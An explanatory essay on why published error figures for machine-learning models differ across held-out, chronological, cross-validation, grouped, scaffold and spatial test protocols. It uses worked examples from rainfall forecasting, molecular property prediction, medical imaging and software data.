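# Why published error figures for machine-learning predictors are hard to compare: held-out, chronological and out-of-fold protocols

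## What an error figure measures, and how the protocol changes it

A machine-learning predictor is a fitted model that outputs a value or a class for a case whose true answer the evaluator withholds. Researchers fit the model on some cases, have it predict others, and summarize its errors as one number, such as an average error of 1.8 degrees for temperature forecasts or a wrong diagnosis rate of 9%. Readers use these figures to choose between models and to decide whether to trust one at all. The figure depends on both the predictor and the protocol, meaning all the choices made in getting an error figure from a predictor and a dataset. These choices include which cases to hold back for testing, how to tune the model, which metric to compute, and which simple forecast (the baseline) to compare it with. Two teams can therefore run the same model on the same records, make no arithmetical mistake,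 and publish different figures.

The test protocol can change which of two models has the lower error. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh, covering 1948 to 2014, to forecast each station's total rainfall for the coming month, among other things. In one set of runs, the team gave a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, only the station code and the date. They compared it with the seasonal average, which is the mean total for that station and calendar month over the training years. Under a random split, with 80% of the station-months used for training and 20% for testing, the forest missed by 77.3 mm on average and the seasonal average by 83.9 mm. When the team trained on 1950–1999 and tested on 2005–2013, the forest missed by 87.1 mm and the seasonal average by 80.3 mm. The seasonal average is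 therefore the better choice for a forecaster, who has to predict future years, even though the random split favours the forest.

The forest won under the random split because shuffling leaves about 80% of the other stations' records for any given date in the training data. Those records help predict the test station's rain because rain tends to fall on many stations at once. The median correlation between two stations is 0.31 for the day's amount and 0.51 for whether it rained. A decision tree can split on year and month until it has isolated, say, July 1987. If the training records in that branch are wet, the tree predicts a wet July 1987 for the test station too. A forecaster can't do this for next July, because that month's rain hasn't been measured yet.

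The daily forecasts show the same effect in more detail. The model predicted whether at least 1 mm would fall the next day and was scored by AUC, the probability that it scores a random wet day above a random dry one (0.5 is chance). For the last column below, Alve and colleagues left out a fifth of the stations at a time, trained on data from the others up to 1999, and tested on data from the stations left out, from 2005 onwards.

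| AUC for next-day rain | Random split | Future years | Future years at unseen stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Random forest with recent rainfall added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Seasonal average | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

The forest's 0.889 on the random split is higher than any model in this comparison scored on future years, even those given the past week's rain. The forest itself scores below the seasonal average on future years and at unseen stations, where the average is network-wide because a new station has no history. A reader who saw only the random-split column would conclude that the calendar predicts tomorrow's rain better than recent weather does.

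To test the explanation, Alve and colleagues used another model, gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When they gave it the mean rainfall at all other stations on the day it had to forecast, its AUC on future years rose from 0.849 to 0.921. Moving the station-and-date version to a random split, with no new input, raised the AUC from 0.849 to 0.867, about a quarter as much.

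The probe supports the explanation, but it does not show that other stations' rain accounts for all of the forest's drop. The splits also differ in their test days and in the amount of training data. Harder test days seem an unlikely cause, since the seasonal average did better on future years than under the random split, and the forest with recent rainfall performed about the same on both. Some of the drop may come from using the year as an input, because a tree that splits on the year has to handle years outside its training data. Gradient boosting with recent rainfall did slightly better on future years once the team removed the year and station code (0.883 against 0.880).

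### Data roles and metrics

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, distinguish three roles for data. Training data are used to fit the model's internal parameters. Validation data guide choices about the model, such as how strongly to constrain it or when to stop training. Test data stay untouched until those choices are final, and only they are used to calculate the published figure. The role depends on how the data are used, not on their label, so a "test set" used to decide when to stop training is validation data. In *RainCheck*, gradient boosting used 10% of its training rows as validation data to decide when to stop.

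The most common metrics take only a few lines of arithmetic. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the general formulas. Suppose four months had 100, 200, 300 and 400 mm of rain, and a model predicted 110, 190, 330 and 350 mm. The errors are 10, −10, 30 and −50 mm.

- The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and averages: (10 + 10 + 30 + 50) / 4 = 25 mm.
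- The root mean squared error (RMSE) averages the squares and takes the root: √((100 + 100 + 900 + 2,500) / 4) = 30 mm. It is never smaller than the MAE, and large misses dominate it.
- R-squared (R²) compares the squared errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the mean of the test answers, here 250 mm: 1 − 3,600 / 50,000 = 0.928. A perfect model scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and a model worse than the constant scores below 0.
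- The AUC counts correctly ordered pairs. If two wet days receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three dry days receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then the wet day has the higher score in 5 of the 6 possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6 = 0.83. Ties count as half.

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the predicted quantity. R² is unitless and compares the model's squared error with that of always predicting the test-set mean, so it can change with the test cases even if the typical error in millimetres stays the same. In *RainCheck*, the station-and-date forest's R² for next-day rainfall amounts was 0.19 under the random split, 0.08 on future years and −0.01 at unseen stations. The last figure means the forest did slightly worse than that constant prediction.

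### Three protocols on the same six cases

Held-out evaluation scores a model on one set of cases not used to fit or tune it, usually chosen at random. Chronological evaluation fits the model on cases from before a cut-off date and scores it on later ones. Cross-validation divides the data into k parts, called folds, and predicts the cases in each fold with a model fitted on the other folds. Each case therefore gets one out-of-fold prediction, from the model that was not trained on it. The evaluator either pools these predictions before scoring them or scores each fold separately.

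The table applies all three to six invented records from two neighbouring stations, A and B.

| Case | Station and month | Rainfall (mm) | Held-out, random | Chronological, cut-off 1 January 2011 | Three-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, June 2009 | 300 | train | train | fold 1 |
| 2 | B, June 2009 | 320 | test | train | fold 2 |
| 3 | A, June 2010 | 500 | train | train | fold 3 |
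| 4 | B, June 2010 | 480 | train | train | fold 1 |
| 5 | A, June 2011 | 250 | test | test | fold 2 |
| 6 | B, June 2011 | 280 | train | test | fold 3 |

A crude predictor could copy the other station's total for the same month if the training data contain it, and otherwise predict the training mean. Under the random split, it predicts 300 mm for case 2 and 280 mm for case 5, which gives an MAE of 25 mm. In cross-validation, every case has its partner in another fold, so the predictor can always copy, and the MAE over all six cases is 23 mm. Under the chronological split, the training data contain no June 2011 record, so it predicts the training mean of 400 mm twice and misses by 150 and 120 mm, an MAE of 135 mm. All three MAEs are calculated correctly with the same rule and records, and only the protocol differs.

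Held-out evaluation and cross-validation agree closely here because both shuffle the cases, but they estimate slightly different things. A single split scores one fitted model, while cross-validation fits k models and, according to *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025), evaluates a modelling strategy rather than any one of them. The practical argument for cross-validation is that its figure depends less on chance. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses five folds because a single 80:20 split can turn out lucky or unlucky. This doesn't help someone who needs a figure for June 2012, because averaging over more shuffles of these six records would still leave a same-month neighbour in training nearly every time.

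### A protocol fixes the quantity it estimates

Each protocol imitates a particular future use, and its figure estimates the error in that use. The 135 mm figure applies to forecasting. The 25 mm figure applies to filling gaps in past records, as when the gauge at station A failed in June 2011 while the gauge at station B kept working. *Imputation of missing sub-hourly precipitation data in a large sensor network* (2020) addresses this kind of problem; one site lacked 19% of its half-hourly values and had 17 other gauges to draw on. Gap-filling can legitimately use rain measured elsewhere at the same moment, so a random split comes much closer to the real task than a chronological one. It may still understate the error somewhat, because a broken gauge tends to lose days in a row while a random split removes scattered records.

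*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) treats each prediction as a task T, described by its inputs and its difficulty, for example its distance from the nearest training observation. For a model f with loss L, cross-validation estimates the expected value of L(T, f) over the tasks generated by the sampling and the splitting scheme. The user wants the expected value of the same loss over the tasks the model will be used for in deployment. Cross-validation is approximately unbiased if the two distributions of tasks match; otherwise, it estimates the error on a different mix of tasks from the one in deployment.

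A convenient protocol can also overstate the error. Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of areas. Pollution varies more in cities, so ordinary cross-validation tested the model mostly on its hardest cases. After they reweighted the test errors to match the whole country, the estimated RMSE was typically 15–35% lower. The size of this correction is uncertain, because the true error across the map is unknown and the reweighted estimate carried only as much information as about 63 equally weighted cases. Their simulations, where the true error is known, give stronger evidence that the correction goes in the right direction.

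Changing the protocol can also raise one model's score while lowering another's. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from measurements taken once a second. A random forest's R² fell from 0.99 under a random split to −0.36 under a chronological one, while that of ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Because the records are only a second apart, a random split gives almost every test record a near-copy in the training data, and the forest can exploit near-copies far better than a linear model can. Chittamuru and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of split "answer different questions". A reader who wanted to forecast fuel use on the next voyage would have picked the wrong model from the random-split figures.

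Reading one kind of error figure as another misleads by different amounts on different datasets. *EasyResearch* (2026) compares the error estimated by shuffled cross-validation on 15 time series with the chosen model's actual error on future data. The estimate was 19% too low on average, but it was too low on only 9 of the 15 series, so someone who checked only one or two series could easily have found no problem.

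Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that a test should hold out new people if the model will diagnose new patients, later records of the same people if it will follow known patients, and whole clinics if it will move to a new site. The paper's reviewers published their reservations in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little's main objection was that when each person's records cluster around their own values, holding out whole people gives the training and test sets different distributions, so the figure is no longer a consistent estimate of the error on new data. Varoquaux, the other reviewer, still held that a method meant for new patients must be tested on new patients. Little also argued that the real fault lies in predictions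 that rely on a confound, which changing the split does not fix. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the sick ones, a model can learn to detect age, and holding out whole people will not expose this because the held-out people show the same pattern. No protocol can overcome this limit by splitting the data differently, because a split cannot add kinds of case that the dataset lacks.

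### Leakage and chance

Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or selection but would not be available in use. Because this depends on how the model is used, Baygin and colleagues reject a universal list of forbidden variables in their guide to validation. *RainCheck* gives two examples. Rain at the other stations on the day of the forecast is available when the forecast goes out, and adding it raised the AUC of gradient boosting on future years from 0.883 to 0.896, a real improvement. Rain at the same stations one day later would be leakage in a forecast but an ordinary input for filling gaps in the data.

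Some error figures do not measure performance in any plausible use of the predictor. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) reports on a model that predicts how many days of shelf life an avocado has left. Its RMSE, with every fruit weighted equally, was 2.42 days under a random split of observations, 3.07 days for fruit absent from training, and 4.68 days for a storage regime absent from training. The 3.07 and the 4.68 correspond to plausible uses. The 2.42 is hard to match with any, because a training record showing that an avocado had six days left on Monday also implies that it had four left on Wednesday. A figure is worse still if the test answers were used to choose the model's inputs. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, this error produced 93.3% accuracy on pure noise, and the accuracy fell to 51.7% when they chose the inputs using only the training data.

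An error figure also depends on chance, because a different random draw gives a somewhat different result. With few test cases the difference can be large. In another of their constructed examples, 20 random test sets of 18 cases each gave accuracies between 77.8% and 94.4%. Repeating the split with new random seeds shows how precise a figure is, but not which use it describes. Chance variation cannot account for the reversals above. In *RainCheck*, the AUCs had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across three seeds, while the forest's random-split and future-year scores differed by 0.054. Chittamuru and colleagues redrew their random split ten times, and the RMSE of every model varied by less than 0.08 litres per hour, while the forest's RMSE rose from 17 to 188 litres per hour under the chronological split.

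Two protocols can rank models differently even when both keep the data in chronological order and neither leaks test data into training. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, forecast daily levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, at 425 European monitoring stations. They ranked three models once with a single fixed cut-off date and once with a cut-off that moved forward as they refitted the models. The two rankings had different winners at 35.3% of the stations. Small changes within one protocol, such as shifting the refitting dates, changed the winner at no more than 4.9% of stations. An agency that plans to refit its model regularly could therefore be right to choose a different model for the same station than an agency that plans to fit its model once.

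## Deciding what must be new in the test set

The first step of an evaluation is to name what will be new to the predictor when it is used. Sometimes only the record is new, as when a model fills a gap in a series it was trained on. Sometimes the patient, hospital, family of molecules or software project is new. Two things can also be new at once, like the future years and unseen stations in the rainfall study. The next step is to split the data by that unit, so that all of one patient's records, for example, go into either the training set or the test set.

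Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing the choice of what must be new with the choice of how to split the data. An evaluator can use one test set, ten folds or one fold per case, and can split by record, patient or hospital in each. Ten-fold cross-validation over single records estimates the error for new records of known patients, while a single hold-out of whole patients estimates the error for new patients. What must be new also determines the number of cases. For a claim about new people, 600 short segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people count as 30 cases.

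### How to carry out each split

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 chest X-rays, five from each of 200 patients at five hospitals, and 100 of the X-rays show a disease. The table lists the steps for making a test set of about a fifth of the data.

| Split | Steps | New in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the X-rays and take 200 | X-ray |
| Stratified | Shuffle the diseased and the healthy X-rays separately; take 20 and 180 | X-ray |
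| Grouped | Shuffle the patient numbers, take 40, and move all their X-rays | Patient |
| Stratified grouped | List patients with and without a diseased X-ray separately; take a fifth of each list | Patient |
| Leave one site out | Train on four hospitals, test on the fifth, and repeat for each hospital | Hospital |
| Similarity-based | Score how alike each pair of X-rays is, join every pair above a threshold into a cluster, and move whole clusters | Any X-ray without a close match in training |

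A random draw of 200 X-rays usually contains between 12 and 28 diseased ones. Stratifying removes this variation by fixing the class proportions, but it still assigns X-rays individually, so nearly every test X-ray has another from the same patient in the training set. A grouped split prevents this but gives up exact proportions, because patients differ in how many diseased X-rays they have. After a grouped split, the evaluator should check that no patient ID appears in both sets.

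Leaving out one site at a time produces only one score per site, so a single unusual hospital out of five can move the average a lot. It also doesn't guarantee that the test patients are new. If someone visited two hospitals, the evaluator has to drop that person's records from either the training set or the test set.

Similarity-based splits help when no column in the data identifies the relevant unit. They put every pair of cases above a similarity threshold in the same cluster and keep each cluster entirely in training or test, so no test case has a training case that similar. But chains of similar cases can merge most of a dataset into one cluster, which leaves little to split.

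### Comparisons that change only the unit

In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) kept the model and the data fixed and varied how the data was split into training and test sets. The study followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 TypeScript projects from the commit (a saved set of changes) that added them. The model predicted which lines developers would later remove, either with the whole file or in a bulk edit. Gurov scored it by concordance, which is how often, in a pair of lines, the one with the higher predicted risk was removed first (0.5 is chance).

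Gurov took the lines added in one half-year and put half of them in the training set. When all the lines from a file were kept on the same side of the split, concordance was 0.83. When lines were kept together by commit or by directory instead, it was about 0.75. A model trained only on lines added before that half-year and tested on lines from it reached 0.72.

The model's inputs were all known when a developer added the line, so the file split did not leak future information into them. But lines added together tend to be deleted together. Of the lines from one commit that developers later deleted, about two thirds were removed in a single later commit. A commit often touches several files, so a file split puts some of its lines in training and the rest in the test set. Gurov first blamed the shared deletions, then checked by keeping all lines of one deletion event on the same side. That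 lowered concordance only to 0.77, whereas the commit split lowered it to 0.75 even though lines deleted together could still fall on both sides. Being added in the same commit therefore seems to matter more than being deleted in the same commit.

Between the file split and the forward test, concordance fell by 0.11 for removal but only about 0.06 for small local revisions. The 0.72 for removal was the highest result from forward tests at five cut-off dates, which ranged down to 0.55. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest concordance of all, but Gurov does not treat it as the most trustworthy figure. It estimates how well the model transfers to projects absent from its training data, which a team training on its own project's history does not need to know.

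In medical imaging, the choice of which unit to hold out can account for most of a score. A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, trained networks to outline three kinds of lung abnormality on 10,423 slices from 89 cases. The original workflow shuffled the slices, so all 89 cases had slices in both the training and test sets. Ivchenko then reran the same training recipe with all of a case's slices kept in the same set. The Dice score below is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area that either outline covers. Both run from 0 to 1, and the figures are means over three training runs.

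| Network and score | Slices mixed | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| FPN, Dice | 0.667 | 0.207 |
| FPN, IoU | 0.503 | 0.118 |
| U-Net, Dice | 0.710 | 0.247 |
| U-Net, IoU | 0.556 | 0.144 |

Changing how training sampled the slices, or which loss it minimized, moved the FPN's Dice score by at most 0.03 under either split, much less than the 0.46 gap between the splits. That gap is too large to attribute to training noise, but the exact score for new patients is uncertain. The patient-disjoint test set holds only ten cases from one fixed split, and repeating the training does not show how much the score would change with ten others. The mixed-split score might apply to a tool that completes a scan after a radiologist has outlined some of its slices, but it does not show how well the model would perform on a scan from a new patient.

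### Units inside larger units

Often there are several possible units, one inside another. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TEA LEAVES, a benchmark built from 682 training runs of machine-learning models, many of them language models. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest of its curve, for example how the training loss will fall. The smallest unit is the run. Runs that resume from or branch off one another form a lineage. They share part of their curve, so the benchmark never divides a lineage between the training and test sets. A sweep is a set of runs that differ in a few settings, such as the learning rate. A source is the project that published the runs.

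The data had no column identifying each run's sweep, so Zhao and colleagues had to infer it. For sources that name their runs, they removed the random code at the end of each name and replaced every number with a placeholder, so that runs whose names differ only in learning rate, model width or date get the same label. For the other sources, they grouped runs by configuration, leaving out the settings that a sweep usually varies.

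They then scored predictors trained on past runs under three conditions. The training data either included other runs from the test run's sweep, excluded that sweep, or excluded the whole source. The first row below gives the mean absolute error, in loss units, of the better of two simple predictors that reuse the shapes of past curves, tested on pretraining runs from one project, Marin. The other rows give skill scores over all pretraining and fine-tuning runs. Skill is one minus the geometric mean, over runs, of the ratio of the predictor's error to the error of repeating the last observed value.

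| Predictor | Sweep seen | Sweep held out | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better shape predictor, MAE on Marin | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Nearest past curves, skill | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Average past curve, skill | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| NCPL, a neural predictor, skill | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

With the sweep seen, the better shape predictor beats the best language model that had no such training, whose MAE on the same runs was 0.150. With the sweep held out, it does slightly worse than that model, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. The first column is for a team adding one more run to a nearly finished sweep, the second is for a team starting a new sweep in an old project, and the third is for a team with no past runs from the project.

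Zhao and colleagues caution against reading the last two rows as evidence that removing more data makes prediction easier. For three of the five groups of test runs, NCPL trained on exactly the same data in both held-out conditions, so its scores there differ only because of randomness in training. Averaging the errors for those groups changes NCPL's skill from 0.28 and 0.46 to 0.37 and 0.39. In another group, all 100 test runs belong to one sweep, which supplied 69 of the 71 runs available for training. Holding out that sweep left the shape predictors with two runs to learn from, and they did worse than repeating the last value. A strict split can therefore raise the error by leaving too little training data as well as by making the test cases unfamiliar, and anyone using one should report how much training data remains.

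### Families of molecules

Chemists want to predict the properties of compounds that nobody has made yet. These compounds often belong to families missing from the training data, but few datasets label the families. The usual substitute for a family label is the Bemis–Murcko scaffold, a molecule's rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. A scaffold split is a grouped split that puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set.

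The table compares it with random splits. The first three rows come from *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), which used one kind of model throughout and averaged three runs. The HIV row comes from *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), and the last row comes from *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026). Both of these rows are for random forests.

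| Predicted property | Measure | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | RMSE | 1.083 | 1.492 |
| Hydration free energy | RMSE | 1.701 | 3.107 |
| Lipophilicity | RMSE | 0.881 | 0.914 |
| Activity against HIV | AUC | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | AUC | 0.972 | 0.959 |

Performance is worse under the scaffold split in every row, but by different amounts, so no fixed correction would convert a random-split figure into a scaffold-split one. RMSE rises by 4% for lipophilicity and by 83% for hydration free energy. The larger figure is uncertain, because that dataset has only 642 molecules and one unlucky split can dominate an average of three.

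Changing how the data are split may or may not change how models rank. In the HIV study, the order of the compared methods hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.964). *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared the internal representation of a molecule-generating network with a baseline of standard chemical descriptors as inputs for predicting a molecule's drug-likeness. The descriptors led by 0.026 under a random split but trailed by 0.019 under a scaffold split, because their score fell while the network's stayed the same.

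Molecules with different scaffolds can still be similar. Chemists often measure this by Tanimoto similarity, the number of small substructures that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the median similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule fell only modestly, from 0.765 under a random split to 0.629 under a scaffold split, for compounds tested on the enzyme CDK2. *Lo-Hi* (2023) reports that under the recommended scaffold split of the HIV dataset, 56% of test molecules still have a training molecule with a similarity above 0.4, which is too many for a test of finding novel compounds.

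Cluster splits group molecules by overall similarity, so they remove more of these relatives. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison on 60 cancer cell-line datasets, in which scaffold splits made models look considerably better at finding active compounds than cluster splits did. But it also cites earlier work by Sheridan, in which splits with very dissimilar test molecules gave estimates that were too pessimistic, and splits by date came closest to the accuracy on compounds made later. Clusters also tend to be very unequal in size, which may make the scores less stable.

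The date split is arguably the most realistic choice for a continuing drug project, since it reproduces the order in which chemists made the compounds, but most public datasets lack dates. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) used data from the drug company Amgen to justify scaffold splits as a substitute. Training and test sets shared fewer scaffolds when split by date than when split at random, and both date and scaffold splits were harder than random ones. These results support scaffold splits over random ones as a substitute for date splits, but they don't show that scaffold and date splits give the same error.

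### Two test sets with the same name

Two papers can both report a "scaffold split" of the same dataset and test on different molecules. For example, suppose a dataset has ten molecules, four with scaffold P, three with Q, and one each with R, S and T, and seven molecules go to training. One common rule assigns the largest scaffold groups to training first, so P and Q fill the training set and R, S and T form the test set. Another rule shuffles the groups with a random seed. If the order is R, P, S, T, Q, the first four groups fill the training set and the three Q molecules form the test set. Neither split puts the same scaffold in both training and test, yet the two test sets have no molecules in common.

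The largest-first rule tends to leave the molecules with the rarest scaffolds for testing. In the GFlowNet study, each of the 3,206 test molecules was the only one with its scaffold. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara, 2026) cites a result from Sun and colleagues on BBBP, a dataset of about 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. The same graph network had an AUC of 0.922 under a seeded "balanced" scaffold split and 0.748 under the largest-first one. That gap of 0.174 is many times the difference between random and scaffold splits in either AUC row of the table above, though the models and data differ.

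*Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) describes the same pattern for several models, with scores on balanced splits often 5% higher, and as much as 20% higher on BBBP. Its comparison therefore excludes the originally published scores of two well-known models. The random seed also affects scores, so naming the splitting rule is not always enough to make them comparable. On one small dataset in *GLACIER* (2026), a model's AUC averaged 0.787 over three scaffold splits, with a standard deviation of 0.121.

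*BARTSmiles* (2022) notes that many papers do not say whether they used the recommended split. In *MolFM-Lite* (2026), 5 of the 32 scaffolds in the BBBP test set also occur in training, so the split is not strictly a scaffold split, but the paper lists its results beside a competitor's published scaffold-split scores. Talkhan and colleagues found that in the standard largest-first split, 3 of the 204 BBBP test molecules also appear in training or validation as a salt or another form of the same compound. Removing such duplicates changed their main comparisons by at most 0.005. In *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026), Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín judged the published comparisons in their field so hard to interpret that they reran about 20 models on common splits.

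### When holding out whole regions overstates the error

Map-makers have argued for years over how far a test set should be from the training data. Places close together tend to be alike, and a random split of clustered field samples gives most test points a near neighbour in training. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) made this criticism of maps of forest biomass in central Africa in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. R² in that study ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the validation method, according to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026). The proposed remedy was spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole blocks of land or drops all training points within a set distance of each test point.

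Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that this method tests the model in the wrong places. A map's error is an average over all its cells. If the samples are spread evenly, most cells have a sample nearby, so testing the model only at locations far from its training samples measures its error under conditions that rarely occur on the map. Holding out a whole region can also remove an entire type of environment from training, which forces the model to extrapolate.

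In their experiment, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth so that they could calculate the real error. They drew 500 sample points, fitted a random forest, estimated its RMSE in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs. Ordinary random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the samples were spread regularly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in all three designs. Roberts (2017), an advocate of blocking, had already warned that blocks can create extrapolation by accident and so overstate the error of interpolation.

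Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring new locations chosen by probability sampling, in which every cell has a known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate even when neighbouring places are alike. But it requires new fieldwork, so it doesn't help someone who has only the existing samples.

Linnenbrink and colleagues reply that the split should match the distances over which the model will have to predict. The evaluator first measures how far each map cell lies from its nearest sample, then chooses folds so that held-out samples lie about as far from their nearest training samples. Suppose map cells are typically 40 km from the nearest sample, but samples within each cluster are only 5 km apart. Random folds would test predictions at about 5 km, and very large blocks might test them at 200 km, instead of the relevant 40 km. *The CAST package for training and assessment of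 spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which leaves out one sample at a time and also drops some of its neighbours from training until the two distributions of distances match.

When Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, the matched folds gave reliable error estimates for random, unevenly spread and clustered samples, but not when the model had to map a separate region. Even the block method was too optimistic in that case, because the new region differed from anything in the samples. Linnenbrink's team advises reporting the error in such cases only for the part of the map that resembles the training data.

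I find this reply persuasive where distance is the main source of difficulty, but distance isn't always enough.

Brenning and Suesse simulated a network whose samples were concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient, as pollution monitors are in cities. Matching distances alone left the estimated error biased. Weighting the test errors to match both distance and environment nearly removed the bias, while leaving out whole blocks tended to overstate the error.

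The same check works for molecules, with similarity in place of distance. Talkhan and colleagues trained models on standard datasets and then applied them to compounds from other sources. For lipophilicity, the median similarity to the closest molecule in the training or validation data was 0.54 in the scaffold-split test set but only 0.29 among the outside compounds, so the scaffold split was too easy a test for that use. For solubility, the two medians were close, at 0.42 and 0.38. The RMSE was still higher on the outside compounds for both properties, perhaps partly because those datasets mix measurement methods. If a chemist plans only small variations on known compounds, and these are closer to the training data than a scaffold split allows, the error figure from that split will probably be too high for them.

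## Splitting by time

If people will use a predictor on future cases, its test cases should come after its training cases. Evaluators split data this way using four main methods, which the table applies to a dataset that covers 2015 to 2024.

| Design | Trained on | Tested on | Choices to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 | Cut-off date |
| Expanding window | 2015–2020, then 2015–2021, 2015–2022 and 2015–2023 | The year after each training period | First cut-off, time between refits |
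| Sliding window | 2015–2020, then 2016–2021, 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 | The year after each training period | First cut-off, time between refits, window length |
| Gap | Any of the above, without the last days or months before each test period | Unchanged | Length of the gap |

A single cut-off date, which forecasters call the origin, gives one fitted model and one score. This suits a model that a team will fit once and leave running. The expanding and sliding designs repeat the test from several origins. As Bergmeir explains in *Forecasting* (2020), the evaluator moves data from the test block into the training set and tests again on what follows. An expanding window keeps all the old data at each step, while a sliding window drops the oldest, which makes sense if old records have become misleading.

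The choice between a sliding and an expanding window affects the score. *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation* (Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on detecting faults in sensor data. The sliding window gave higher median scores and less variation between folds, particularly for deep networks, while random forests scored about the same under both. The higher score doesn't make the sliding window a better estimate, and a team that will refit on all its data needs the expanding-window score even if it is lower.

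A gap between the training and test data is necessary when outcomes become known only after a delay. Suppose a model forecasts a river's level seven days ahead, and the first test forecast is made on 30 June. On that date, the most recent forecast with a known outcome is the one from 23 June. The examples from 24 to 29 June have outcomes in July, so the evaluator has to leave them out of training, even though their inputs are older than the test case. A gap can also simulate a delay between fitting a model and using it. If the gap is longer than the real delay, the estimated error will usually be too high.

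Some methods leave a gap on both sides of the test observation. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes one for tuning models. To test on observation t out of T, it trains on observations 1 to t − l − 1 and t + l + 1 to T. With T = 100, t = 50 and l = 3, the training set is observations 1–46 and 54–100. The gap weakens the correlation between training and test data, but the model still trains on observations later than the test one, so the result is not the error of a real forecast.

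### Horizon, timestamp and available inputs

Every chronological design also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, forecast daily temperature with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. With a single cut-off, its RMSE rose from 1.66 degrees one day ahead to 1.75 at two days and 2.03 at three. An evaluator who averages over horizons should therefore list them. The averaging method also matters, because medians are less sensitive to unusual series, whereas an arithmetic mean reveals that such series exist (*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022).

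One record can have several dates. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted software vulnerability reports by publication date. They rejected the year in each report's ID number and its last-modified date, neither of which shows when the report came out.

Timestamps don't always show which data were available before an outcome was recorded. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) predicted the next day's answers on a questionnaire that doctors fill in for intensive-care patients. Every form is stamped 14:00 to mark the 24-hour period it describes, and the data don't show when the doctor filled it in. It is therefore impossible to tell exactly which measurements a model could have used before the doctor answered.

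They therefore tested two cutoffs for the model's input measurements. The first was six hours before the new form's 14:00, which let in data from the day being predicted. With this cutoff, the model's macro-F1 was 0.0019 higher (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0031) than that of a simple rule that mostly copies yesterday's answers. Macro-F1 gives rare and common answers equal weight. With the second cutoff, at the previous form's 14:00, the lead was 0.0001 and the interval included zero.

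The ship-fuel study shows that a model can lose accuracy when it is limited to inputs available at the time of prediction. A ship's speed through the water predicts fuel use well, but a planner can't know it before departure without a forecast of the currents. When Chittamuru and colleagues replaced it with speed over ground, which a planner does set in advance, the share of predictions within 15% of the true value fell from 89–90% to 83%. They also left out engine speed and thrust, which already reflect much of the fuel use. Even the 83% may be optimistic for planning, because the wave data came from a reconstruction of past conditions and a planner would have only a forecast.

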